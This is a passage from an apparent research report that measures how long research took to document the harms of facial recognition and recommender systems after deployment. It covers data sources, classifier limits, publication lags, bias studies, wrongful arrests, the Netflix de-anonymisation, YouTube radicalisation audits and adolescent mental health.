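The databases are also a poor guide to when companies fixed problems. Editors of the AI Incident Database began recording responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and by March 2025 only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had a recorded response, according to Richards and colleagues. A missing response does not show that the harm continued.

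### Research records

OpenAlex is a free index of scholarly works from all fields. arXiv is a website where researchers, especially in physics, mathematics and computer science, post preprints. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, maintains the Merged Academic Corpus, which contains information on over 280 million scholarly articles from five platforms, according to the project's *Documentation*.

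A search of such a collection can miss many papers without any sign that it has. Gringras and Salahshoor's first search of OpenAlex stopped at a row limit after 76,940 records, and a second search without the limit found another 35,363. They then examined a random sample of papers that their keywords had missed on two related topics, and estimated that the search had found only about 60% of the relevant papers on those topics. For example, the search would have missed a paper that tested GPT-4 but called it "a conversational assistant" in its title and abstract. They add that OpenAlex under-represents non-English research and some conferences.

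Missed papers can only make the first measurement look later than it was. The best remedy is to follow the references in the earliest papers a search finds, since researchers usually cite earlier work.

The dates in an index can be wrong as well. Gringras and Salahshoor meant their collection to end on 1 April 2026, but OpenAlex gives later dates for 348 of the papers. One is dated November 2026, two months after the version of the study that mentions it. Journals sometimes date an article by a forthcoming issue, which may explain such cases.

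#### How a classifier finds safety papers

Nobody can read every AI paper to decide which ones concern safety, so the Emerging Technology Observatory trained a classifier to do it:

1. Staff read a set of articles and marked each as safety research or not, refining their definition over several rounds.
2. They assembled simple rules for guessing whether an article concerns safety, based on keywords and on other clues, such as the year of publication. They kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%, which means that at least 74 of every 100 articles a rule picked out really did concern safety.
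3. They used these rules to put rough labels on a whole training set, then trained the classifier on the labels.
4. They tested the classifier on articles they had set aside and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

The 74% is a minimum for the rules, not the accuracy of the finished classifier. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* acknowledges that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and says readers should treat its figures as estimates.

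False positives matter most in the early years of a field, when real safety papers are rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 AI papers in one year concern safety, and that a classifier finds all 50 but wrongly includes 1% of the others. It will return about 150 papers, two thirds of them mistakes. If 2,000 of 20,000 papers concern safety in a later year, the same classifier will return 2,180, of which only 8% are mistakes. The earliest "safety paper" on a list is therefore the most likely to be a mistake, and accepting it unread would make the measured delay too short.

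A classifier may learn to overlook early safety research if a rule uses publication year as a clue and assumes that older articles are less likely to concern safety. Research would then seem to have started later, and grown faster, than it did.

The Observatory's definition of safety research covers robustness, explainability and bias, but leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning and tends to leave out policy research. It also requires side effects to follow directly from what the system does. The record might therefore omit an early paper on the privacy risks of facial recognition, but would probably include one on making image recognition work in fog, even though that paper doesn't measure harm to anyone.

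The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures also omit articles published only in Chinese. If researchers in China measured a harm first and published in a Chinese journal, the delay would appear to last until someone repeated the work in English. Recent years are incomplete because the data arrive with a lag. The figures now cover 2019 to 2024, according to the Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. That range excludes Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 paper, and a harm that researchers first studied in 2025 would appear unstudied.

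#### From manuscript to publication

A finished study can take months to appear in a journal. Gringras and Salahshoor use median times from submission to publication of 189 days in medicine, 155 in coding, 231 in education and 97 in scientific reasoning. They took these figures from earlier research on academic publishing rather than measuring them in their own collection, so the actual delays for AI papers may differ.

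A preprint can remove this wait. Suppose a study of an educational chatbot appears in a journal 365 days after the chatbot's release, and the journal took the median 231 days to publish it after submission. If the researchers had posted the manuscript on the day they submitted it, the delay would have been 134 days. Saving 231 days would make little difference to a delay of 17 years.

The effect on comparisons is more serious because preprints are routine in computer science and less common in many other fields. If an analyst used preprint dates for language models and journal dates for recommender systems, research on language models would look faster even if both groups had worked at the same speed. Where there is no preprint, the date the journal received the manuscript gives a fairer comparison, although the public could not yet read the study.

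Preprints need checking too, because authors revise them. The first version of Gringras and Salahshoor's preprint, posted on 5 May 2026, lacked one of the statistical tests in the September version. Similarly, the version whose date an analyst uses could lack a measurement of harm that appears in another version.

Of the 4,757 papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check for a testing date, 18.4% gave one. The share was 28% in medicine and only 5% in coding. For papers without a date, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Their main result, the median gap between the tested models and the best available, depends heavily on this assumption. It is 14.84 points if the assumed interval is zero and 3.83 points if it is a year.

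### Safety work that companies never publish

Technology companies can object that publication records leave out much of what they do. When the news site Semafor reported on an Observatory study that found safety to be a small share of AI research, it noted that some safety research never becomes a public paper and that companies would argue that safety is part of their ordinary work. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor in that study. Semafor also observed that big technology companies had begun to publish less after ChatGPT set off commercial competition in generative AI, though Strauss and colleagues still found hundreds of company papers on safety and reliability up to March 2025.

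The lack of a published paper does not prove that a developer never tested for a harm. If engineers found a harm and removed it before release, the case will not appear in any list of harms, and leaving out such successes makes developers look slower than they are. If engineers found the harm but the company released the product anyway, the public record will show research trailing deployment, even though the company had the evidence before release.

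The record can show when people outside the company could have known about the harm. A regulator or a hospital cannot act on a test result it has never seen, and independent researchers cannot check whether the test was any good. A study's publication date is also the latest date on which somebody could have first measured the harm.

Secrecy is a greater problem for trends than for single cases. If companies test more but publish less, the delay measured from public records could grow even as companies find harms sooner. Lawsuits, leaks and the companies' own reports sometimes reveal when a company first found a harm. Both that date and the date the finding became public are then worth recording, because they show how long the company knew before the public did.

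## How far did research trail facial recognition?

Facial recognition was in public use before the Super Bowl trial in Tampa. *Super Bowl Surveillance* (Woodward, 2001), a paper for the research institute RAND, reports that West Virginia's motor vehicle department had used it since 1998 to catch duplicate and false driving licence applications. The London borough of Newham added it to its street cameras the same year. Mexico's government used it in 1999 to remove duplicate entries from the electoral register, and casinos used it to spot card counters.

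The start date is therefore 1998 at the latest, with no known day or month. The Tampa deployment has an exact date, 28 January 2001. Hidden cameras scanned about 100,000 people entering the stadium and flagged 19 with criminal histories, none of them serious, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Cameras Scanned Crowd at Super Bowl for Criminals*. Police made no arrests. A search of police contracts could easily have missed this deployment, because the supplier lent the system to the police for free.

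Wide use came later. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) places the start of widespread commercial adoption in the 2010s, when people began unlocking phones with their faces and social media sites began tagging photographs. The start of wide use can reasonably be rounded to 2010, though 1999 is also arguable because Mexico's electoral register covered tens of millions of people.

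### Warnings within a week

Critics objected within days of the game. Clifford Stoll, who writes sceptically about technology, asked the Los Angeles Times whether police would frisk him if his nose was shaped like the gangster John Dillinger's. On 1 February, four days after the game, the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to Tampa's mayor and city council. The ACLU (2001) warned of unreasonable searches and constant surveillance, and asked whether officials had seen any evaluation of how well the system worked. It did not suggest that the software might make more mistakes with some groups than others.

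Woodward argued in May 2001 that facial recognition would be fairer than human officers. The software measured distances and angles between points on the face and ignored skin colour, he wrote, so it could not rely on racial stereotypes. He accepted that it would sometimes match the wrong person, but thought officers would reduce this risk by confirming each match. Later tests contradicted his claim about fairness, because a program can measure every face the same way and still misidentify some people more often than others. The wrongful arrests described below show that confirmation by officers can also fail badly.

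The first warnings about surveillance and mistaken identity came within four days of deployment. But researchers may have measured unequal error rates before anyone campaigned about them.

### The first measurements of error

Tampa's police began using a second system on the streets of Ybor City, a nightlife district, on 29 June 2001. The ACLU obtained the operators' logs under Florida's open-records law. *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002) reported that the logs recorded 14 possible matches on four days in July, all of them false. In two cases, the system had matched a man with a woman. The system had never correctly identified anyone in the database, and the police stopped using it on 11 August.

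This audit of a deployed system appeared six months after the system went into use, but its evidence was thin. After 20 July the logs were blank, either because the police had set the software to require a closer match or because the operators had stopped recording false alarms. The logs also didn't include the number of faces scanned. Stanley and Steinhardt cite a newspaper report of about five alarms a night, and of 457 faces captured on the night a reporter visited. These figures suggest roughly one false alarm per hundred faces, but don't show who was most at risk of one.

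The US government's Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2002 was much larger. Its organisers, who included the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested software from ten suppliers on 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people, taken from visa applications in Mexico. The best systems' identification rates were 6 to 9 percentage points higher for men than for women. They also did better with older people, identifying about 62% of those aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42. The report came out in March 2003, just over two years after the Super Bowl. It was the earliest measurement discussed here to show unequal accuracy in commercial systems, but it could not compare racial groups because the photographs came from Mexican applicants.

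Racial comparisons took longer. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2020) surveys research on whether systems that recognise people by their bodies work equally well for everyone. The earliest face study in its table, from June 2009, found better performance for men, older people and East Asians. A study from January 2011 found that algorithms developed in Asia were better at recognising Asian faces, while those developed in Europe were better at recognising white faces.

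In October 2012, Brendan Klare and colleagues published a test of six facial recognition algorithms, three of them commercial. They used police photographs from Pinellas County, Florida, grouped by sex, race and age. The commercial algorithms were consistently less accurate for women, Black people and those aged 18 to 30. Their accuracy was about 5 to 10% lower for Black faces than for white ones. The researchers also trained their own algorithm and found that training it on a single racial or age group improved its accuracy for that group. Training on a balanced mixture gave high accuracy for every group.

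This study appeared almost 12 years after the Super Bowl. It tested commercial products on the kind of photograph that police search, offered a possible remedy, and had a co-author from the FBI. Anyone buying facial recognition for a police force after 2012 could have asked the supplier about the problem.

### Gender Shades and the companies' response

Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 paper, *Gender Shades*, reached a much wider audience. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and ran them through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs misclassified the gender of 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, depending on the company, but of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

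The programs had to classify each face as male or female, not match it to an identity. The photographs could not have been used to test matching because the collection has only one image of each person, as Drozdowski and colleagues note. The vendor test and Klare and colleagues' study provide better end dates for measuring how far research trailed on unequal accuracy in identity matching.

All three companies released new versions of their systems within about seven months of the publication of *Gender Shades*. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in January 2019. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Megvii and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM.

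Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. The contrast suggests that public criticism contributed more to the improvement than general technical progress did, although two companies make a small comparison group. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested face analysis, not the facial recognition it sold to police. Amazon was right about the distinction, but this did not show that its recognition product was equally accurate for everyone.

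In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police forces without a national law. Microsoft went further in 2022, when it retired or restricted features said to infer a person's emotional state, gender or age, as the Congressional Research Service notes. This was a more complete fix than lowering an error rate, and it came about four years after *Gender Shades*.

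### NIST's report of December 2019

For its report on demographic effects, NIST directly tested identity matching by 189 algorithms from 99 developers. It used about 18 million photographs of 8 million people, from sources such as police records, visa applications and border crossings. The report separates two kinds of error. A false negative means the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, which might leave a traveller stuck at a passport gate. A false positive means it matches photographs of two different people, which can lead police to the wrong suspect.

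False negatives usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, according to the summary by Drozdowski and colleagues. False positives varied far more. In comparisons of pairs of photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Women, elderly people and children also had more false positives. Exceptions included some algorithms developed in China, which had low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

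Before *Gender Shades*, NIST already had methods for assessing demographic differences in facial recognition, and some results. It had helped to run the 2002 vendor test, and a NIST report from August 2010 again found more false negatives for women than for men. Biometric Update's claim, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that *Gender Shades* prompted NIST to start assessing these differences can therefore be only partly right, though the paper may well have made the subject more urgent.

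### When did research become sustained?

The survey by Drozdowski and colleagues also makes it possible to date the tenth study. Its table of research on bias lists 39 studies of faces, and its reference list gives a month for each. These are the totals by year.

| Year | Face studies | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2 | 2 |
| 2010 | 2 | 4 |
| 2011 | 1 | 5 |
| 2012 | 2 | 7 |
| 2013 | 1 | 8 |
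| 2014 | 0 | 8 |
| 2015 | 2 | 10 |
| 2016 | 1 | 11 |
| 2017 | 1 | 12 |
| 2018 | 6 | 18 |
| 2019 | 17 | 35 |
| 2020 (to April) | 4 | 39 |

The tenth study, on recognising children's faces as they grow, dates from September 2015. By this measure, sustained research began 14 years and 7 months after the Super Bowl and about 17 years after West Virginia's deployment.

This date depends on which studies count. The table omits the 2002 vendor test, and adding it moves the tenth study back to May 2015. The table also omits a November 2002 paper on whether face recognition algorithms do worse with faces of another race, as people tend to. Drozdowski and colleagues cite that paper only for the human effect, and its main purpose was to study human psychology. Adding both moves the tenth study back to November 2013. The table must omit other studies too, since its second entry is a meta-analysis, which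 combines the results of earlier studies.

A stricter count moves the tenth study later, to July 2017. It excludes two of the first ten studies, one because it tested software that estimates age and the other because it was the meta-analysis, which made no new measurements. Counting only the studies that considered race, including those two, also gives July 2017. On these counts, sustained research began between 13 and 16 years after the Super Bowl, but the delay could be shorter if a fuller search found more early work.

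By any count, most of the research came late. Of the 39 studies, 27 date from 2018 or later, including 17 from 2019 alone. Drozdowski and colleagues suggest that press coverage may explain the interest in race. The surge also followed *Gender Shades*, but timing alone cannot separate the paper's influence from that of the growing use of facial recognition or the general boom in AI research.

Most of the early studies tested verification, in which the software compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Police usually need identification, in which the software searches a database for a face. Only 5 of the 39 entries list identification among the functions tested. The first of these, from February 2018, concerned children, and the first to include race was NIST's report of December 2019, nearly 19 years after the Super Bowl. Differences in verification are good evidence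 of similar differences in identification, but search results also depend on the size of the database and who is in it.

### Wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because of a false match in January 2020, a month after NIST's report. When the case became public that June, it was the first known wrongful arrest of this kind in the United States, but at least two others had happened earlier. StateScoop's *Facial recognition software tallies second wrongful arrest* reported the case of Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police had arrested in 2019 over a stolen phone. Police in New Jersey had arrested Nijeer Parks earlier that year, in February.

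Other cases took years to emerge. In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the ACLU in April 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 wrongfully arrested people and the date of each arrest. These dates show how many of the 14 arrests had already happened when earlier counts were published. Those counts come from Marketplace's *How facial-recognition technology can lead to wrongful arrests* (2023), Wessler's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024), and the Washington Post, as cited in the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025).

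| Date of count | Arrests publicly known (at least) | Arrests on the 2026 list that had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 5 | 8 |
| April 2024 | 7 | 9 |
| January 2025 | 8 | 11 |
| April 2026 | 14 | 14 |

The figures in the last row match only because the list was new, and cases from 2025 and 2026 may still be unknown. The dates of known cases can also be uncertain. The ACLU's list puts the arrest of a Florida man, Robert Dillon, in August 2024, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) puts it in 2023 and calls him Richard. The earlier date would raise the middle figure for April 2024 from 9 to 10.

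The case of Kimberlee Williams shows how an arrest can stay off such lists. Williams, from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list, and someone on it ran the picture through facial recognition software. The investigator told police in one county about the software but gave no details, and told police in the other two only that the suspect had been "recognized", according to Yu and Wessler. Her case joined the public list almost five years after her arrest.

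The total also depends on who is counting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented arrests as of March 2026, and the ACLU listed 14 a month later. By June the ACLU knew of 15, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that in November a federal judge allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a Kentucky detective over a 2024 arrest. He was not on the April list but could be the fifteenth person in the June total, so the documented number is at least 15, and perhaps 16.

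Klare and colleagues' study came out more than six years before the earliest of these arrests. Research on racial differences therefore did not lag if the delay is counted from the first known wrongful arrest instead of the first deployment. The evidence was available, but police still treated a match as proof.

Equal error rates would not have prevented every case either. Most of the people on the list are Black, which fits the higher false match rates, but Kimberlee Williams is white. Drozdowski and colleagues also warn that a criminal database can reflect past bias in who ended up in it. Police procedure adds a further risk. Yu and Wessler report at least seven cases in which officers put the person chosen by the software into a photo lineup and a witness picked out the same face. Such a lineup is a poor check because the software has already selected someone who looks like the suspect.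 Detroit's police have since agreed not to seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup.

### Old software in police service

The studies above measured bias in facial recognition generally, but a police force also needs to know whether the version it uses is biased. Britain's Police National Database uses a facial recognition program that Cognitec released in 2020. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested it for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. The error rates were higher for women, older people and people with darker skin, according to Biometric Update.

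The test was published between five and six years after the software's release. The delay after deployment was shorter if the Home Office installed the program some time after its release. Researchers had already found the same fault in other programs, including an earlier Cognitec product, which was one of the three commercial programs in Klare and colleagues' study. The delay in this case was therefore in checking a deployed product for a known fault.

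Cognitec replied that several upgrades since 2020 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. Others in the industry similarly say that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups. NIST's data partly support them. In 2019, NIST had already found a few highly accurate identification algorithms with no detectable difference in false positive rates between groups. Cognitec's results in NIST's tests have also improved. Biometric Update reports that the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024.

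A rate of 0.5% still means one false match in every 200 comparisons between different people in that group. Other tests have found differences in newer systems. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2023 study, sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security, in which 99% of 158 facial recognition systems produced higher similarity scores for people with lighter skin. A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the system's threshold for a match, so the study showed unequal performance but not how many people the systems would fail to match. A 2025 study at the same test facility found a larger gap in an earlier step, detecting that a face is present. In some realistic conditions, certain systems built on older, non-proprietary methods detected 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but about 76% of darker-skinned people.

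The industry's reply is weakest where customers don't use the best algorithms. The police were still using version 5.5 of the program in the Police National Database, although the current version is 5.9. In Australia, the New South Wales police licensed a Cognitec algorithm in 2011 and dropped it in 2025 without ever updating it, according to Biometric Update. Improvements in the newest products would not have helped the people whose faces that force searched in those 14 years.

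### The intervals compared

The table below measures delays from three starting points. Two of them, 1998 and 2010, have no exact date, so the intervals from them are differences between calendar years. For racial differences in identity matching, the most defensible delay from the Super Bowl is 8 to 12 years. The first comparison of any racial groups came after 8 years, and the study that found lower accuracy for Black people came after 12.

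| Milestone | Date | From West Virginia's first use (1998) | From the Super Bowl (28 January 2001) | From wide use (about 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ACLU's letter about surveillance | 1 February 2001 | 3 years | 4 days | −9 years |
| First audit of false alarms, in Tampa | 3 January 2002 | 4 years | 11 months | −8 years |
| Vendor test finds lower accuracy for women | March 2003 | 5 years | 2.1 years | −7 years |
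| First racial comparison in the survey | June 2009 | 11 years | 8.4 years | −1 year |
| Klare and colleagues find lower accuracy for Black people | October 2012 | 14 years | 11.7 years | 2 years |
| Tenth face study in the survey | September 2015 | 17 years | 14.6 years | 5 years |
| *Gender Shades* (face analysis only) | January 2018 | 20 years | 17.0 years | 8 years |
| NIST's report on demographic effects | December 2019 | 21 years | 18.9 years | 9 years |

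## How far did research trail recommender systems?

Recommender systems can do more kinds of harm than facial recognition, which harms people mainly by identifying the wrong person or tracking the right one. The harms of recommender systems have little in common, and range from revealing what someone has watched to showing a depressed teenager more videos about suicide. Researchers measured some of them within weeks and others only after two decades, so a single figure for the delay across the whole technology would mean very little.

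Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, described an early recommender for Usenet, a worldwide collection of online discussion groups. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the program calculated how closely each pair of readers had agreed in the past. Suppose that Ken's scores average 3. Meg, who has always agreed with him (a correlation of 1), gives a new article 2 points more than her own average. Lee, who usually disagrees with him (a correlation of −0.8), gives it 1 point less than his. The program then predicts Ken's score:

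3 + (1 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1)) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 4.6

Lee's dislike raises the prediction, because Ken tends to like what Lee doesn't. Modern feeds use far more data, such as clicks and viewing time, but they also put the items with the highest predictions at the top.

### When recommenders came into use

GroupLens was barely in use in 1994. An earlier version had four test users at the University of Minnesota, and the later trial that Miller, Riedl and Konstan described had only 250 users and lasted seven weeks. Amazon is a better starting point for wide use. In 1998, when it had millions of customers, it introduced its best-known method, which recommends products similar to those a customer has already bought or rated.

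Facebook has two possible starting dates. It launched News Feed on 5 September 2006, according to Fortune (2016). An algorithm chose the stories at first, but by 2009 a series of changes had turned the feed into a real-time stream, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign* (2009). Ranking returned on 23 October 2009. Facebook's *Simplifying the Stream* (2009) told developers that an algorithm would pick popular stories, partly by counting likes and comments. Counting from the second date shortens every delay for Facebook by 3.1 years.

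YouTube says its recommendations began in 2008. TikTok reached users outside China in 2017 and became widely used in the United States after it absorbed the rival app Musical.ly on 2 August 2018.

Some complaints about these systems came immediately. Facebook users objected to News Feed in September 2006 because it broadcast their activity to their friends, and the company added privacy controls the same month, according to HuffPost's *Facebook News Feed Timeline*. Anyone could see that problem by logging in, but harms that no single user could see, such as a feed that hid one side of a political argument, took much longer to study.

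### Fake ratings

In 1994, Resnick and colleagues argued that readers had a reason to rate honestly, since false scores would worsen the predictions they later received. That reason applies to an ordinary reader, but not to a publisher who opens fifty accounts to promote a book and never looks at the recommendations.

Michael O'Mahony, Neil Hurley and Guénolé Silvestre tested such an attack in *Promoting Recommendations* (2002). They showed that adding fake users to a set of recorded ratings could raise a chosen item's predicted scores for real users. Two years later, in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Shyong Lam and GroupLens co-creator John Riedl found that fake users had much less effect on methods that compare items, as Amazon's did, than on methods that compare people.

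The first measurement therefore came about four years after Amazon's deployment. Both teams worked with recorded ratings, so they measured how vulnerable the methods were, not how much cheating went on in real shops. They didn't need any company's permission, because research groups had already published large sets of film ratings.

### The Netflix Prize, day by day

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars to anyone who could sufficiently improve its recommendations. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with numbers in place of their names. Its website assured customers that it had removed all identifying information.

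Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, computer scientists at the University of Texas, posted a preprint on 18 October, 16 days later. In *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*, they imagined an attacker who knows a few films that someone has rated, and roughly when. The attack has three steps:

1. Compare the known ratings and dates with every record in the data, and give each record a score for similarity.
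2. Give more weight to obscure films. The weight is 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. Accept the best match only if its score beats the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise, report no match.

An attacker could pick out 99% of the records using eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, with dates accurate to within 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of the records. Narayanan and Shmatikov also matched some records to public reviews on the Internet Movie Database and inferred the reviewers' apparent political views from films they had rated only on Netflix.

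Netflix took much longer to act. It called the findings "absolutely without merit", according to Narayanan and Shmatikov's *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010). On 6 August 2009 it announced a second contest with richer data, including customers' demographic details. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, raised concerns that October. According to the agency's closing letter, by Mithal (2010), Netflix had agreed to suspend the contest. The letter is dated 12 March 2010, which is 1,257 days after the first release and 1,241 days after the preprint. The suspension prevented only a second release, because contestants had already downloaded the first.

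The delay also depends on which version of the paper is counted. The FTC's letter cites the conference version, which it dates to 5 February 2008. Using that date instead of the preprint's would lengthen the delay from 16 days to 491 and place the research after the first contest had ended, rather than in its third week.

The delay becomes negative if we search even more strictly for the first measurement. In August 2006, two months before Netflix released its data, Dan Frankowski and colleagues showed in *You Are What You Say* that the films people mentioned in a public forum could identify their supposedly private ratings on MovieLens, a recommendation site run by the GroupLens researchers. Naren Ramakrishnan and colleagues had warned of related dangers in *Privacy Risks in Recommender Systems* in 2001.

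### Unequal results and narrower views

Research on whether recommenders serve some groups worse than others started much later. The earliest well-known test is *All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, which Michael Ekstrand and colleagues presented in February 2018 at the same conference as *Gender Shades*. They ran standard recommendation methods on film ratings and music-listening records. They found that accuracy varied with users' age and gender, though the smaller group did not always get the worse recommendations.

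This came 20 years after Amazon's deployment, and a lack of data cannot explain the delay. The film ratings came from MovieLens, which had published them with each user's age and gender in 2003, so a researcher could have run much the same test 15 years earlier. A more likely explanation is that the field judged its methods by average accuracy and few people thought to calculate accuracy separately for each group.

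The idea that recommenders might narrow people's views is much older. Resnick and colleagues warned in 1994 of "a fracture of the global village into many small tribes", each isolated from the others. They thought some division was inevitable, even desirable, because nobody could read everything. They also suggested that ideas might still spread between groups, for example because people could belong to several at once.

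Daniel Fleder, Kartik Hosanagar and Andreas Buja tested this in 2010 with data from a music service, and found that people who received recommendations became *more* alike in what they bought. A year later, the activist Eli Pariser made the worry famous with his book *The Filter Bubble*. The best-known warning therefore came after a first measurement had suggested the opposite, though for songs rather than politics.

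Outsiders could not directly test how Facebook's ranking affected the political news people saw. Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic published the first large test in May 2015, eight and a half years after News Feed began. They used data on 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Ranking reduced the amount of news from the other side by about 5% for conservatives and 8% for liberals, but users' choice of friends had a larger effect. The result supports a mild version of Pariser's claim for this unusual group of users.

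### YouTube and radicalisation

In March 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards ever more extreme videos. Derek O'Callaghan and colleagues had already tested part of this idea in *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble*, an August 2013 preprint. They collected the videos that YouTube listed as related to extreme right ones, and found that someone who watched an extreme right video was likely to be offered more. But they didn't show that people followed these suggestions, or that anybody's views changed.

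*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, which Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues posted in August 2019, drew the most attention of any study. They analyzed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels and found that many people who had once commented only on milder channels later commented on far-right ones. This pattern fits Tufekci's account, but it could also have arisen because people's views were changing for other reasons and they went looking for such videos. The researchers could collect only the recommendations shown to a user with no viewing history.

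Later audits disagreed. In December 2019 Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev reported that the algorithm steered viewers away from extreme channels, but they too used recommendations without personal history. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed the browsing of about 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019 and found little sign that recommendations drove people to far-right videos (2021). Annie Chen and colleagues recorded what 1,181 people saw and watched in 2020 and found that most viewers of extremist channels already subscribed to such channels or arrived from links elsewhere, and that many already held strongly resentful views about race or gender (2023). But Muhammad Haroon and colleagues, who ran 100,000 automated accounts, found that accounts trained on very right-wing videos received a growing share of recommendations from extremist and conspiracy channels (2023).

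These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an automated account that always follows the recommendations can reach videos that few people would. The evidence on real viewers is a better guide to how common the harm was. It suggests that recommendations didn't lead large numbers of people from ordinary videos to extremism, though it can't rule out serious effects on a few.

Narayanan's experience shows how much harder YouTube was to study than Netflix. In December 2019 he criticised Ledwich and Zaitsev's study for ignoring personalisation, and said his own students had worked on the question without producing anything publishable. He doubted that anyone outside the company could measure radicalisation well. Netflix had given researchers half a million viewing histories, while YouTube kept its histories and algorithm private. European law has since given some researchers a right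 to request such data. The harm in the Netflix case was also somewhat easier to study, because the privacy risk lay in a fixed file and researchers didn't have to track changes in people's opinions over several years.

YouTube also changed the system before most of the evidence arrived. On 25 January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, seven months before Ribeiro and colleagues posted their study. Press criticism seems to have been enough to prompt the change without a settled measurement.

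### Adolescent mental health

The American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in March 2011. In a widely reported study published in November 2017, Jean Twenge and colleagues analysed surveys of about 500,000 American adolescents and found that those who spent more time on screens, including social media, had more symptoms of depression. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski responded in January 2019 with a study that drew partly on the same surveys. They tried thousands of defensible ways of analysing the data and concluded that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being.

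Neither study measured recommendations. A survey of screen time counts three hours of messaging friends the same as three hours of watching an endless video feed. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022), whose design was better for identifying causes, found that students' mental health worsened as Facebook spread from college to college. But most of that expansion happened before News Feed existed, so their finding is weak evidence about ranking.

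Audits of recommendations to teenagers came later. In December 2021, 3.4 years after TikTok merged with Musical.ly, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had registered a dozen automated TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds and that the app had served them tens of thousands of weight-loss videos within weeks. The test showed what a teenager might see but did not measure the effect of seeing it. In 2022, five years after the London teenager Molly Russell died, the coroner found that algorithms had sent her some harmful material she had not asked for.

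The companies sometimes had evidence sooner. An internal Facebook slide from 2019 stated that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and the public learned of it only through a leak in September 2021. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems.

Even official reviewers have not agreed on what the research shows. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared reports from three American bodies. The Surgeon General's Office wanted further limits on children's access to social media. The National Academies found that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population, and the American Psychological Association concluded that social media was neither inherently good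 nor bad for young people. The three reports cited similar kinds of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

### Experiments on people's feeds

Surveys cannot easily separate a feed's effects on people from differences in who uses it most. Companies can test those effects with experiments because they control the feed. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional tone of the posts that 689,003 users saw, and its researchers reported in 2014 that the tone of the users' own posts changed very slightly. Independent researchers had to wait longer for experiments on this scale.

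Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, published a randomised experiment in July 2023. They assigned about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users to either their usual feed or a chronological one for three months around the 2020 American election. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes, including how polarised they were, did not measurably change.

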